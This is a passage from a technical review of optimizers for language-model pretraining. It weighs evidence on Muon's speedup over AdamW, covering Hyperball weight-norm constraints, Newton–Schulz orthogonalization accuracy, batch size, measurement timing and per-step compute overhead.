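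$\widehat{W}$ is a matrix with a fixed norm, and the two $\gamma$ vectors hold a learned multiplier for each row and each column. At every step, the optimizer divides the multipliers out of $W$, takes a Muon or Adam step on $\widehat{W}$, rescales $\widehat{W}$ to its fixed norm, updates the multipliers with Adam and recombines them with $\widehat{W}$ into $W$. The model uses only $W$, and training needs neither weight decay nor warmup.

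On a 181-million-parameter model trained on 25 billion tokens, fixing the norm gave most of the improvement, and learned multipliers improved the results further. Fixing the norm of each row, each column or the whole matrix worked almost equally well. Multipliers for both rows and columns worked better than multipliers for either alone or a single multiplier per matrix. The best learning rate for the matrices stayed roughly the same as the model was widened from 181 million to 1.29 billion parameters.

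They then trained mixture-of-experts models with 270 to 810 million active parameters, or 1.2 to 6.7 billion in total. On these models, Muon had a compute multiplier of 1.55× over AdamW, and magnitude–direction decoupling raised it to 2.01× (interval 1.94× to 2.11×). The fitted exponents were nearly identical, so both leads stayed about constant over the tested range. On the largest model, the average over five benchmarks was 45.2% for AdamW, 47.6% for Muon and 48.7% for the new method.

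The baselines depend on hyperparameter transfer, though. Hägele and colleagues tuned the matrix learning rate of each optimizer on the smallest model. For larger models, they halved AdamW's and Muon's learning rates each time the width doubled. The derivation in the previous section suggests that Muon's rate shouldn't fall with width. But they also doubled weight decay, which leaves $\eta\lambda$ unchanged. At equilibrium, Muon's matrices would then turn as fast as they would without the scaling, so the error may matter less than it seems to. The researchers say they didn't verify the rule for Muon and didn't separately tune the learning rates of the layers that Adam trains. Some of the improvement from 1.55× to 2.01× could come from slightly mistuned baselines.

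Their own method needed no adjustment for width, but longer runs needed a lower learning rate. They scaled the learning rate as $1/T^{0.25}$, where $T$ is the number of training tokens, and noted that the right exponent is unsettled. Controlling the angular step removes one tuning problem, but it doesn't determine how large the step should be at each training budget.

### Is it the constraint or the schedule?

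Hyperball both holds the weights at a fixed norm and changes how the angular step varies over the run. Under weight decay, the angular step falls as the weight norm grows, even when the learning rate is constant. Under Hyperball, it follows the learning rate schedule. If this difference in the angular step accounts for the gain, ordinary Muon could match Hyperball with a better schedule.

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, first tested whether Hyperball helps by removing the outward part of each update. They derived the exact angle of a step, where $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the update:

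$$\tan(\text{angular step}) = \frac{\eta U\sqrt{1-c^2}}{(1-\eta\lambda)R - \eta c\,U}$$

When $c$ is zero and the step is small, the angle is almost exactly $\eta U/R$. In their runs, $c$ changed quickly at the start and then stayed slightly negative, which had little direct effect on the angle. In the AdamW example above, $c$ is about −0.06, which shortens the turn by roughly 0.2%. The outward lean has a much larger effect over many steps because it raises the weight norm.

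They then recorded the angular effective learning rate of a Muon run with Hyperball and adjusted ordinary Muon's learning rate at every step to match it. They also did the reverse. In both directions, changing only the learning rate largely reproduced the other optimizer's loss curve.

Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), including Kaifeng Lyu, one of Hyperball's inventors, got the same result in *Puro-2B* with a 170-million-parameter model. Muon with Hyperball finished at a loss of 3.029 and ordinary Muon at 3.073, but ordinary Muon reached 3.030 when they matched its angular steps to Hyperball's. The original gap of 0.044 doesn't measure Hyperball's advantage, because the first ordinary Muon run used the base learning rate schedule from the Hyperball run.

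Yuan and colleagues proved that the two kinds of optimizer are equivalent for scale-invariant networks. Suppose two runs start from the same weights and see the same batches. If their updates point in the same direction and turn the weight matrices equally far at every step, the matrices keep pointing in the same direction, so the two runs have the same loss throughout. To make the updates agree, the method has to rescale each gradient before it enters the momentum average, because the gradient of a scale-invariant loss halves when the weights double.

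They also extended the method to networks that aren't scale-invariant by computing the gradient at a rescaled copy of the weights. The method reproduced the target's final loss to within about 0.0003 in both types of network. It also closely followed the target's training loss in a 500-million-parameter model trained on 70 billion tokens, about 7× the Chinchilla budget.

Their experiments also show how much the comparison depends on the end of the schedule. They tuned the peak learning rates separately for both optimizers and got these final losses with a standard 124-million-parameter network:

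| Final learning rate, as a share of the peak | Muon with weight decay | Muon with Hyperball |
|---|---|---|
| 0% for both | 3.217 | 3.212 |
| 10% for both | 3.238 | 3.238 |
| 10% for Muon, 4.7% for Hyperball | 3.238 | 3.221 |

The 4.7% in the last row was measured with ordinary Muon. When the learning rate fell to 10% of its peak, the angular step fell to an average of 4.7% of its peak because the weights had grown. With the same final ratio, Hyperball was 0.017 ahead. Yuan and colleagues conclude that Hyperball keeps its lead after this correction, and that ordinary Muon can match it by adopting the transferred schedule, which also gave 3.221.

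But ordinary Muon did better than either of them, at 3.217, when its learning rate fell to zero. With that schedule for both optimizers, Hyperball led by 0.005, which is close to run-to-run noise, and the comparison used only one random seed. At this size and budget, the experiments don't show a reliable advantage for Hyperball over Muon with a good schedule.

Xiao and colleagues warn that the choice of schedule matters more with Hyperball. A faster-decaying schedule helped Muon with Hyperball reach a loss of 3.28 in 3,150 steps on a small public benchmark, 25 fewer than another Hyperball entry. In other runs, speeding up the early phase this way led to a worse final result than ordinary Muon. Hägele and colleagues also found that a standard schedule, which holds the learning rate constant and lowers it only in the last fifth of the run, no longer worked well once the weights had a fixed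 norm. In ordinary training, the angular step shrinks gradually as the weights grow, but with a fixed norm the schedule has to produce that decline.

Hyperball is still useful despite the equivalence. When Yuan and colleagues transferred its behavior to ordinary Muon, the resulting schedules had a long warmup and a different peak learning rate for each matrix, which someone tuning one learning rate for the whole model would be unlikely to find. Liu, Zheng and colleagues also showed that working with angular steps makes results easier to predict. They fitted a loss-curve formula to four runs without Hyperball and applied it to two runs with Hyperball. The typical error was 0.25 when the formula used the learning rate and 0.021 when it used the ratio of learning rate to weight norm.

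If the schedule of angular steps explains most of Hyperball's gain, constant weight decay may have limited Muon's performance in the 1.2-billion-parameter runs, and a lead of 1.1× would understate Muon's potential. But AdamW also had constant weight decay in those runs. The 20–30% lead is for Muon using Hyperball over AdamW without Hyperball, so it combines the effects of the optimizer and the schedule.

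In the same public benchmark, Hyperball helped Adam more than it helped Muon. AdamW took 5,625 steps to reach a loss of 3.279 and tuned Muon took 3,325, a 1.69× lead. With Hyperball, Adam reached 3.274 in 4,875 steps, while Muon still took 3,325 to reach 3.278, so Muon's lead shrank to 1.47× or less. Training Adam with Hyperball at 1.2 billion parameters, from 1× to 8×, would show how much of the 20–30% comes from Muon.

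## Singular values in larger weight matrices

The angular step measures how far an update turns a whole weight matrix. Muon also makes the update roughly equal in strength in every direction of the matrix. This approximation gets harder as matrices grow, which could reduce Muon's lead over AdamW. But equalizing the update also seems to help wide layers use their extra width, which could increase the lead.

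### Newton–Schulz iteration

A matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches vectors along perpendicular directions, and a 1,536-by-6,144 matrix has 1,536 of them. In a momentum matrix, singular values are large in directions where recent gradients were strong and consistent, and small where they were weak or canceled out.

To bring every singular value close to 1, Muon uses a short series of matrix multiplications called *Newton–Schulz iteration*. It first divides the momentum matrix by its norm, so that the squared singular values sum to 1 and none exceeds 1. It then repeats

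$$X_{k+1} = \left(aI + bS_k + cS_k^2\right) X_k, \qquad S_k = X_k X_k^\top$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, so the middle term is a multiple of $XX^\top X$. If $X = U\Sigma V^\top$, then $XX^\top X = U\Sigma^3V^\top$, because the inner rotations cancel. Each round therefore keeps the singular vectors the same and changes each singular value $x$ to $p(x) = ax + bx^3 + cx^5$.

The original version of Muon runs five rounds with the same polynomial, as Huang (2026) notes in *How Much Orthogonalization Does Muon Need?*:

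$$p(x) = 3.4445x - 4.7750x^3 + 2.0315x^5$$

These coefficients are also the default in PyTorch. The table follows five singular values through the rounds.

| Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.11 | 0.72 | 1.09 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 1.11 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.034 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 0.70 |
| 0.001 | 0.0034 | 0.012 | 0.041 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
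| 0.0001 | 0.00034 | 0.0012 | 0.0041 | 0.014 | 0.048 |

The larger values never settle at 1. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Convergence of Practical Muon* that the polynomial maps 1 to 0.701, so values that get close to 1 keep moving between roughly 0.7 and 1.2. Jordan accepted this in exchange for a steep curve near zero. The two-by-two matrix from the first section has singular values of 10 and 0.1. These enter the iteration as about 1 and 0.01, and both come out at 0.70, which removes the 100-fold difference between them.

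For very small singular values, the cubic and quintic terms hardly matter, and each round multiplies the value by 3.4445, or by about 485 over five rounds. Below about 0.001, the output is therefore nearly proportional to the input, and Muon treats those directions much as gradient descent with momentum would.

Better coefficients can help only so much. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Cost-free Spectral Estimation for Adaptive Newton--Schulz in Matrix Optimizers*, proved a lower bound on the worst error that $K$ rounds of any such polynomials must leave when the singular values range from $\rho$ to 1:

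$$\text{error} \ge \left(\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}\right)^{5^K}$$

With five rounds, the bound is 0.002 for $\rho = 0.001$ but 0.54 for $\rho = 0.0001$. A matrix whose singular values span a factor of 10,000 therefore needs more than five rounds, however well the rounds are tuned.

### How much accuracy matters

Muon can train well without orthogonalizing its updates accurately. Huang trained GPT-2 Small with different numbers of orthogonalization rounds and with an exact decomposition. One round of the original polynomial gave a validation loss of 3.373, four rounds gave 3.2809 and five gave 3.2822. The exact decomposition also gave 3.2809.

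Huang also tested a cubic polynomial that takes less computation and uses different coefficients in each round. Its five rounds multiply very small singular values by only about 119, so 0.001 ends at 0.12, compared with 0.47 for the original polynomial. On mixture-of-experts models with 1, 2 and 4 billion total parameters, its loss differed from the original polynomial's by −0.0008, −0.0001 and +0.0010. All three differences are within normal run-to-run noise, though the cubic did relatively worse as the models grew, as one would expect if small singular values matter more at scale.

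Using too few rounds can still raise the loss considerably. On a 160-million-parameter model, Topollai and Choromanska used polynomials designed for singular values down to 0.00001 and got losses of 2.808, 2.761, 2.754 and 2.752 with four, five, six and eight rounds. Going from four rounds to five lowered the loss by 0.047, more than Muon's 0.040 lead over AdamW at 300 million parameters and 1× in the eleven-optimizer grid. Going from six to eight lowered it by only 0.002.

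They also found that attention matrices have a much wider spread of singular values than feed-forward matrices. Their method estimates each matrix's singular values during the iteration and picks a polynomial to suit them. With five rounds, it lowered the loss by 0.010 at 160 million parameters and by 0.007 at 300 million, and it also helped at 1 billion. The gain didn't grow between the two smaller sizes. However, all the models trained on 20 billion tokens, so the larger ones had fewer tokens per parameter.

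### Singular values that shrink with model size

Whether five rounds remain enough depends on how small the singular values get in larger models. Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2026) measured this in *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon*, using seven GPT-2-style models with 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter. They tracked the momentum of the attention and feed-forward matrices in four layers, located at a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth and at the end. They divided each momentum matrix by its norm, as Muon does, and recorded several points in the distribution of its singular values, including the median.

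After a short initial phase, the singular values settled at levels that depended on the layer and the model size. These levels decreased as power laws in model size $N$. In most layers the exponent was about −0.25, so a model 32 times as large had singular values a bit less than half as big. In the last layer they fell much faster, with exponents as steep as −0.96.

The mild decline mostly follows from normalization. A wider matrix has more singular values, but their squares must still sum to 1, so each value shrinks as 1/√width if the distribution keeps its shape. Between the smallest and largest models, width grew 5-fold and parameters 36-fold, which gives an exponent of −0.22 in parameter count. In the last layer, the distribution's shape must change, with a few directions accounting for a growing share of the momentum.

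Magakyan and colleagues extrapolated the medians to a model with 300 billion parameters, about 100 times larger than any they trained. The table also shows how each median would change after the original five rounds and after the ten rounds DeepSeek used for V4. DeepSeek runs the original polynomial eight times and then a gentler one twice.

| Matrix | Median at 2.8B | After five rounds | Predicted median at 300B | After five rounds | After ten rounds |
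|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention queries, three quarters through | 0.005 | 1.15 | 0.0014 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Attention output, last layer | 0.001 | 0.47 | 0.00005 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

They conclude that five rounds will still work for most layers at 300 billion parameters, but that some of the last layers will need more rounds or better coefficients. They recommend choosing the number of rounds separately for each layer, since every round takes computing time.

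Their only loss experiment used models with 77 to 354 million parameters, so they didn't measure how the number of rounds affects loss in large models. They computed exact singular values, gave full strength to the largest ones and set the rest to zero. Keeping the top 90% of directions matched full Muon, and keeping the top half was nearly as good. Full Muon reached the same loss in 80–90% as many steps as the version that kept the top quarter, and in 50–55% as many as the version that kept the top tenth.

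Losing three quarters of the directions in every matrix would therefore cut a 1.4× speedup over AdamW to between 1.1× and 1.3×, and losing nine tenths would eliminate it. Both estimates are pessimistic for large models, because the power laws predict trouble only in some of the last layers, and Newton–Schulz weakens the directions with small singular values but doesn't remove them.

### Wide layers and effective rank

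Jha and Reagen (2026), in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, studied how trained networks use the width of their feed-forward layers. Their results suggest that Muon's advantage could grow with model size. Feed-forward layers expand each token's vector to a larger inner width, apply a nonlinear function and compress it again. Doubling the inner width adds parameters, but the new dimensions help only if the model uses them.

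To measure this, they collected the inner vectors for many tokens and computed how the variance divides among independent directions. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance in direction $i$, then the *hard rank* is

$$R = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Four directions with equal shares of the variance have a hard rank of 4. If one direction has 70% of the variance and the other three have 10% each, the hard rank is 1.9, since the model mostly uses a single direction.

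They trained a GPT-style model with 160 million parameters at eight inner widths from 768 to 6,144 and fitted $R \propto D^\beta$, where $R$ is the hard rank and $D$ is the inner width. An exponent of 1 means that doubling the width doubles the hard rank. They ran separate fits for tokens of different frequencies. The results are clearest for rare tokens, which make up 97.5% of the vocabulary but only a third of the text.

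| Optimizer | Learning rate | Exponent for rare tokens | Share of variation the fit explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.001 | 0.32 | 64% |
| AdamW | 0.003 | 0.44 | 66% |
| AdamW | 0.006 | 0.12 | 4% |
| Muon | 0.01 | 0.80 | 97% |
| Muon | 0.02 | 1.02 | 81% |
| Muon | 0.04 | 0.96 | 93% |

Muon's lowest exponent is well above AdamW's highest, so the choice among these learning rates doesn't explain the gap. Doubling the width raises the hard rank by 36% at AdamW's highest exponent and by 74% at Muon's lowest. At 350 million parameters and four widths, the exponents were 0.39 for AdamW and 1.13 for Muon. Each combination of optimizer and width had only one run.

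A higher hard rank doesn't necessarily mean a lower loss. When Jha and Reagen trained the 160-million-parameter AdamW models for twice as long, loss improved at every width, but the rare-token exponent fell from 0.44 to 0.18. The widest model lost so much hard rank late in training that it ended with a lower hard rank than a model half as wide.

Muon had a lower loss than AdamW at every width, but its lead didn't clearly grow with width. Calculated from the published perplexities (the exponential of the loss), the lead varies between 0.17 and 0.22 across the eight widths of the smaller model, with no steady trend. For the larger model, it is 0.18, 0.17, 0.19 and 0.21, from narrowest to widest. If Muon's extra hard rank lowered the loss by an amount that grew with width, the lead should rise more clearly.

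The AdamW baseline also looks weak. Muon's lead is about three times the 0.065 that Wen and colleagues measured at 130 million parameters and 1×. AdamW trailed Muon at every width even when trained on twice as many tokens, which implies a speedup of more than 2×. AdamW's loss was also higher at the largest inner width than at three quarters of that width, although a wider model should do at least as well. The runs used no warmup and a weight decay of 0.01, a tenth of the best value Wen and colleagues found for AdamW. A better-tuned AdamW might also benefit more from added width.

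Jha and Reagen's tests of Dion connect the two studies. Dion is a relative of Muon that updates only a chosen fraction of directions at each step and carries the remainder over to later steps. When Dion updated half the directions, its rare-token exponent was 0.88, close to Muon's. When it updated a sixteenth, the exponent was 0.40, slightly below AdamW's. So if Newton–Schulz failed on most directions in a large model, Muon could also lose its advantage in hard rank.

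Dion's losses also suggest that neglecting directions hurts performance more in wider layers. With a sixteenth of the directions, its loss was 0.073 higher than Muon's at the smallest inner width and 0.111 higher at the largest, and the gap grew at nearly every step in between. But Magakyan and colleagues note that Dion's developers found that low-rank updates caught up with full-rank ones as the model grew. They attribute this to the carried-over remainder, which Muon doesn't have.

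### Effects on Muon's lead at scale

Incomplete orthogonalization could shrink Muon's lead in very large models, but it probably doesn't explain the drop to 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters. On the fitted power law, the median singular value for the last layer's attention output would be about 0.0018 at that size, and five rounds would raise it to about 0.77. Other matrices should do better, except for some in the last layer. Wen and colleagues' models have a different architecture, so their singular values may differ.

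The problem is also fixable. Ten rounds bring even the medians predicted for 300 billion parameters to 1, though each step then takes more computation. Muon's lead might shrink with model size if a developer keeps five rounds, but it might not if they add rounds where needed.

The effect of hard rank is more speculative. Muon's lead could widen if it keeps turning extra width into useful dimensions while AdamW doesn't, but the measured losses show no such widening up to 350 million parameters. Jha and Reagen varied only the inner width of the feed-forward layers, whereas developers usually scale the whole model. They also leave open whether raising the hard rank directly would improve a model.

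No published sweep compares Muon at five and ten rounds with AdamW at several sizes above a billion parameters. If ten rounds increasingly outperformed five as models grew, the approximation would be reducing Muon's lead. The same test is needed at longer training budgets, because Magakyan and colleagues trained every model at 1× and estimated the settled levels from steps 1,300 to 1,500.

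## Batch size, time of measurement and running cost

Larger models usually train on more GPUs, with more tokens in each batch and for more steps. An apparent effect of model size on an optimizer's lead can therefore come from the batch size, when in training researchers measure the loss, or how long each step takes.

### Gradient noise

The variance of the noise in a gradient estimate is inversely proportional to batch size, so using four times as many tokens halves the typical error. For example, if a weight's true gradient is 0.01 and the estimate from a single token is typically off by 10, the typical error with 16,384 tokens is 10/√16,384, or about 0.078, almost eight times the true gradient. With a million tokens it is about 0.01, as large as the true gradient.

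Momentum averages out some of this error. If the errors at different steps are independent, a running average with constant β multiplies the typical error by

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}}$$

This factor is 0.23 for β = 0.9 and 0.022 for β = 0.999. The table shows the remaining error in the example as a multiple of the true gradient.

| Tokens per batch | No averaging | β = 0.9 | β = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
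| 16,384 | 7.8 | 1.8 | 0.17 |
| 1 million | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

A slower momentum average removes more noise, but it also includes gradients from hundreds of steps ago, when the weights were different. The slower average is worth using with batches of 16,384 tokens, where ordinary momentum leaves more noise than signal. With batches of a million tokens, there is much less noise left to remove. AdEMAMix, a variant of AdamW, adds a second momentum average with a β of 0.999 or more, so it should help most with small batches.

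Matrix-based optimizers should benefit from larger batches. Muon makes the weak directions of the momentum as strong as the dominant ones, which helps only if the weak directions carry signal. In a small batch they may be mostly noise.

Khona and colleagues found that Muon and SOAP trained stably and kept their quality at batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse. They suspect that with so little gradient noise, AdamW's running average of squared gradients becomes a poor guide to step size. When they changed the batch size from $B$ to $B'$, they multiplied the learning rate by $\sqrt{B'/B}$, which keeps the noise in each update the same size. They didn't tune the learning rate separately for each optimizer and batch size, so the rule may suit AdamW less well than the other two.

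### A benchmark with a different ranking

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained about 2,900 Llama-style models of 124 to 720 million parameters, varying both batch size and model size. Their ranking of the optimizers differed from that of the eleven-optimizer grid. The two versions of Muon they tested differ mainly in weight decay. D-Muon, the version from Moonshot AI, applies it to all parameters, while basic Muon doesn't apply it to the matrices inside the layers.

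| Parameters | Tokens per batch | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 124M | 16,000 | D-Muon leads at 1 billion tokens, AdEMAMix in longer runs; MARS and basic Muon trail AdamW |
| 124M | 131,000 | AdEMAMix leads in longer runs, with SOAP and D-Muon also ahead of AdamW |
| 124M | 262,000 | AdEMAMix leads and MARS is second |
| 210M | 131,000 | Almost the same as for 124M |
| 720M | 1 million | AdEMAMix and MARS lead by a wide margin; D-Muon holds up and basic Muon gets worse |

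Between the last two rows, the model grows more than threefold and the batch almost eightfold, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. The rows for 124 million parameters isolate the effect of batch size because the model stays the same. In those rows, MARS rises from behind AdamW to second place as the batch grows, so the larger batch probably explains part of its strong result at 720 million parameters. Lion also gains from larger batches at 124 million parameters but does poorly at 720 million.

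Basic Muon's results get worse as the model grows but D-Muon's don't, so the two versions would lead to opposite conclusions about scaling. Semenov and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to weight decay. This fits the account that a matrix without decay keeps growing and turns less at each step.

In Semenov and colleagues' tests at 720 million parameters, SOAP beat AdamW in runs of up to about 1× the Chinchilla budget, but AdamW did better in the longest runs, at about 3.4×. In Wen and colleagues' grid, SOAP still led AdamW at 16×. Semenov and colleagues generally tuned each optimizer near 1× and kept those settings for longer runs, which may have hurt SOAP more than AdamW.

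### Is the disagreement about batch size?

Wen and colleagues think the disagreement comes largely from batch size. The most heavily tuned runs in the other benchmark used roughly 20,000 and 100,000 tokens per batch, while their own tuned runs used at least 400,000. They chose large batches partly because they trained on 128 TPU chips, which smaller batches would not use fully. They consider those chips equivalent to about 12 H100 GPUs, while the other group seems to have used one to eight H100s. They argue that averaging optimizers such as MARS and AdEMAMix have an advantage with small, noisy batches, and that this advantage fades as batches grow.

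This explanation fits AdEMAMix's lead at small batches, but MARS did badly at the smallest batch size and improved as batches grew. Both optimizers also had a wide lead at a batch size of a million tokens, more than twice the smallest tuned batch in the grid.

Tuning is a better explanation for the 720-million-parameter results, since the learning rates carried over from smaller models may have been too low. The other benchmark provides some evidence for this. Semenov and colleagues tried five learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.002 on the 124-million-parameter model, and SOAP and D-Muon both did best at 0.002, the highest rate tried, so their optimum could be higher. MARS performed about equally well across the whole range, so a rate that was too low would have hurt it little.

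This doesn't explain away AdEMAMix's results. Wen and colleagues didn't include it in their grid, so nobody has compared it with Muon under their larger batches and higher learning rates.

Keeping the batch size fixed can also distort a sweep. The *critical batch size* is the size beyond which adding tokens to a batch no longer saves a proportional number of steps. It tends to rise as the loss falls, so Khona and colleagues expect larger models to reach high critical batch sizes earlier in training. A batch of half a million tokens is therefore relatively small for a 1.2-billion-parameter model at 8×, even if it is ample for a 130-million-parameter model at 1×.

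The fixed batch size could account for part of Muon's shrinking lead in the grid. NAdamW, which Wen and colleagues group with the variance-reducing optimizers, almost caught up with Muon at the largest size and longest budget, where noise from a fixed batch would matter most. Training the 1.2-billion-parameter model at 8× with batches of one, two and four million tokens would test this. If Muon's lead over both AdamW variants grew with the batch, batch size would explain some of the decline.

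### When to measure the loss

Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times while the learning rate decays. Large steps bounce the weights around, which adds to the loss. This extra loss fades as the learning rate falls, and the curves can cross because its size differs between optimizers. Suppose it is 0.03 for optimizer A and 0.08 for optimizer B, and that without it their losses would be 3.00 and 2.97. Before the decay, A has the lower loss, at 3.03 against 3.05. After the decay, B has the lower loss, by 0.03.

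The loss curves in the grid also tended to exaggerate the gaps between optimizers early in training, and many optimizers improved quickly and then leveled off. Changing only the weight decay could produce the same pattern. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only final checkpoints, and name Moonshot AI's Muon paper as an example of work that relies on intermediate ones.

A run that ends with a high learning rate has a similar problem, because some of the bouncing remains in its final loss. The original SOAP experiments lowered the learning rate only to 10% of its peak. They also used little weight decay and added a *z-loss*, a penalty that keeps the model's raw output scores from drifting. Semenov and colleagues tested these settings on a 583-million-parameter model with batches of 2 million tokens. AdamW overtook SOAP when they lowered the final learning rate to 1% of the peak,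 raised the weight decay to 0.1 and removed the z-loss. Because they changed all three settings, the reversal can't be attributed to the learning rate alone.

### Sophia

Sophia's developers reported a 2× speedup over AdamW, but Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup on models below 500 million parameters when they fully shuffled the training text.

Shuffling probably matters so much because momentum cancels gradient errors only if they differ from step to step. If neighboring batches come from the same part of the dataset, their errors are similar and don't average out. Large steps then pull the model toward the text in those batches, so AdamW does best with small steps.

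Sophia's results also depend on the length of the run. Semenov and colleagues found that it could beat AdamW in 8,000-step runs of the 720-million-parameter model but did much worse in longer ones. On the 124-million-parameter model with batches of 131,000 tokens, it diverged shortly after 130,000 steps. Wen and colleagues saw the opposite trend, with Sophia moving slightly ahead of AdamW as models or budgets grew. The studies differ in batch size and learning rate, and neither shows which difference reverses the trend.

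### The cost of a Muon step

An optimizer that needs fewer tokens saves less time if each of its steps takes longer. For an $n \times m$ weight matrix with $n \le m$, passing one token through the matrix takes $nm$ multiplications and about as many additions, and computing the gradients takes roughly twice as many operations as that. A batch of $B$ tokens therefore takes about $6nmB$ operations.

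Muon's extra work is the Newton–Schulz iteration. According to *Gram Newton-Schulz*, each round takes $4mn^2 + 2n^3$ operations in the usual implementation. Dividing the cost of $T$ rounds by the cost of the batch gives

$$\text{overhead} = \frac{T(4mn^2 + 2n^3)}{6nmB} = \frac{Tn}{B}\left(\frac{2}{3} + \frac{n}{3m}\right) \le \frac{Tn}{B}$$

The overhead grows with width because the iteration multiplies matrices together, while processing a token only requires multiplying a matrix by a vector. It falls as batch size increases because Muon runs the iteration once per step, however many tokens the step contains. The table gives the upper limit, $Tn/B$, for four models.

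| Model | Width | Tokens per batch | Rounds | Overhead, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.7M parameters | 256 | 4,096 | 5 | 31% |
| 33.6M parameters | 384 | 4,096 | 5 | 47% |
| 1.2B parameters | 1,536 | 0.5 million | 5 | 1.5% |
| 8B parameters | 4,096 | 25 million | 16 | 0.3% |

The first two models are from *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, the third is from Wen and colleagues and the last is from Khona and colleagues. From the smallest model to the largest, width grows 16-fold but the batch grows about 6,000-fold, so the relative overhead falls sharply even with three times as many rounds. Extra rounds for the small singular values of large models would add little computation in a dense model like this one.

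Muon's overhead is larger in mixture-of-experts models, because each token passes through only a few experts but Muon has to orthogonalize the matrices of all of them. In one model that Khona and colleagues trained, each token uses 6 of 128 experts, so an expert processes on average only 1.2 million of the 25 million tokens in a batch. With 16 rounds and a shorter side of 1,856, the overhead for the expert's matrices is up to 2.5%, compared with 0.2% for a matrix of width 2,688 that processes every token.

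### Equal data and equal time

Operation counts can badly underestimate the time Muon takes. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, AdamW did better on the language models when both optimizers trained for the same length of time, because Muon's steps took longer. When both trained on the same amount of data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons (five random seeds for each of four models), by an average of 4.8% and 7.0% on the two language models.

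When the optimizers ran for equal time, AdamW's final validation loss was 3.6% lower than Muon's on the smaller language model and 0.7% lower on the larger, though the second gap was within the margin of error. Muon kept its lead on the two image classifiers.

In the smaller language model, Muon's optimizer call took 63% of the training time, compared with 9% for AdamW's. Muon's call took 1.7 times as long as the rest of the step, although its arithmetic should have added at most 31%. Its share was lower in the wider model, at 56%, although the formula predicts a higher share there. Small matrices probably leave much of a GPU idle. *DMuon* (2026), from the company X Square Robot, reports that processing 16 matrices of size 1,024 by 1,024 together, rather than one at a time, cuts the time per matrix by up to a factor of three.

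Muon processed tokens at 38% and 47% of AdamW's speed on the two language models. To match AdamW's training time, it would have had to reach the same loss with about 2.7× and 2.1× fewer tokens, a larger saving than any careful comparison has found. In a single-seed test on the larger model, cutting the Newton–Schulz iteration from five rounds to three reduced training time by 22% and raised the average validation loss over the run by 0.7%.

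These timings don't carry over to large models, which have far more tokens per batch, and may not even carry over to other small-scale setups. Semenov and colleagues timed their optimizers on one GPU, with 16 sequences per batch and models from 30 million to 1 billion parameters. All took about the same time except SOAP, which slowed down the most as models grew. However, lucaslingle notes in *AdamW or Muon?* that the fixed time Muon adds to each step can still matter at realistic batch sizes, and moved from comparing the two optimizers at equal steps to comparing them at equal time.

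### Muon on many GPUs

Large training runs split each weight matrix across many GPUs. AdamW can update each piece separately, but Muon needs the whole matrix. In the simplest solution, every GPU collects the full gradient and runs the same Newton–Schulz iteration, which duplicates work and adds communication at every step.

DMuon instead assigns each matrix to one GPU, which computes the update and sends the new weights to the others while they do other work. Its developers timed both approaches against AdamW on Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model.

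| GPUs | AdamW, seconds per step | Simple Muon | DMuon | DMuon's overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.59 | 5.93 | 2.72 | 4.8% |
| 32 | 2.62 | 6.03 | 2.64 | 0.5% |
| 256 | 2.84 | 6.22 | 2.85 | 0.2% |

With the simple version, a 1.4× token speedup would turn into a slowdown because each step takes more than twice as long. With DMuon on 256 GPUs, almost all of the speedup would remain. The overhead falls as GPUs are added because each one has fewer matrices to update. It was 17.6% for a robotics model on eight GPUs. The developers put the average overhead at about 2%, but the 24 measurements in their table average 3.3%.

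In NVIDIA's tests on its own hardware, switching from AdamW to Muon lowered the speed of the model's own computation by 2% for Kimi K2 and 4% for Qwen3 30B, both mixture-of-experts models. Muon required about 5% as many operations as the model itself in both cases, so it took less time than expected from its share of the operations, presumably because GPUs multiply large matrices very efficiently.

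Other work reduces the arithmetic or the communication. *Gram Newton-Schulz* rewrites the iteration so that most of it uses a small $n$-by-$n$ matrix instead of the full $n$-by-$m$ one. For a matrix four times as long as it is wide, this takes 68% fewer operations than the usual implementation. It cut the measured time for orthogonalization by 40–50%, and validation perplexity stayed within 0.01 of the standard version's. Orthogonalization had taken 2–17% of total training time, depending on the setup. *MuonBP* has each GPU orthogonalize its own piece of a matrix and orthogonalizes the full matrix only periodically. When it did so every five steps, it matched Muon's performance with a fifth of the communication in the optimizer step.

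An overhead of 2% to 5% would reduce a 1.4× token speedup only slightly, leaving it above 1.33×. The smallest lead in the eleven-optimizer grid, Muon's 1.09× at 1.2 billion parameters and 8×, would fall to between 1.04× and 1.07×, saving only 4–6% of the training time.

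## Fitting the results and extrapolating

The sweeps that vary both model size and training budget stop at about 1.5 billion parameters, a thousandth of the size of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, so researchers fit a formula to small runs and extrapolate to larger models. Small errors in the fitted constants can then change the prediction from a growing advantage to a shrinking one.

### Level and slope

Suppose that each optimizer's loss follows $L = A\,C^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is compute. On log-log axes this is a straight line. $A$ sets its level and $\alpha$ its slope. Setting AdamW's loss equal to a new optimizer's loss at compute $C$ gives the speedup:

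$$\text{speedup}(C) = \left(\frac{A_{\text{AdamW}}}{A_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/\alpha_{\text{AdamW}}} C^{\,\alpha_{\text{new}}/\alpha_{\text{AdamW}}\,-\,1}$$

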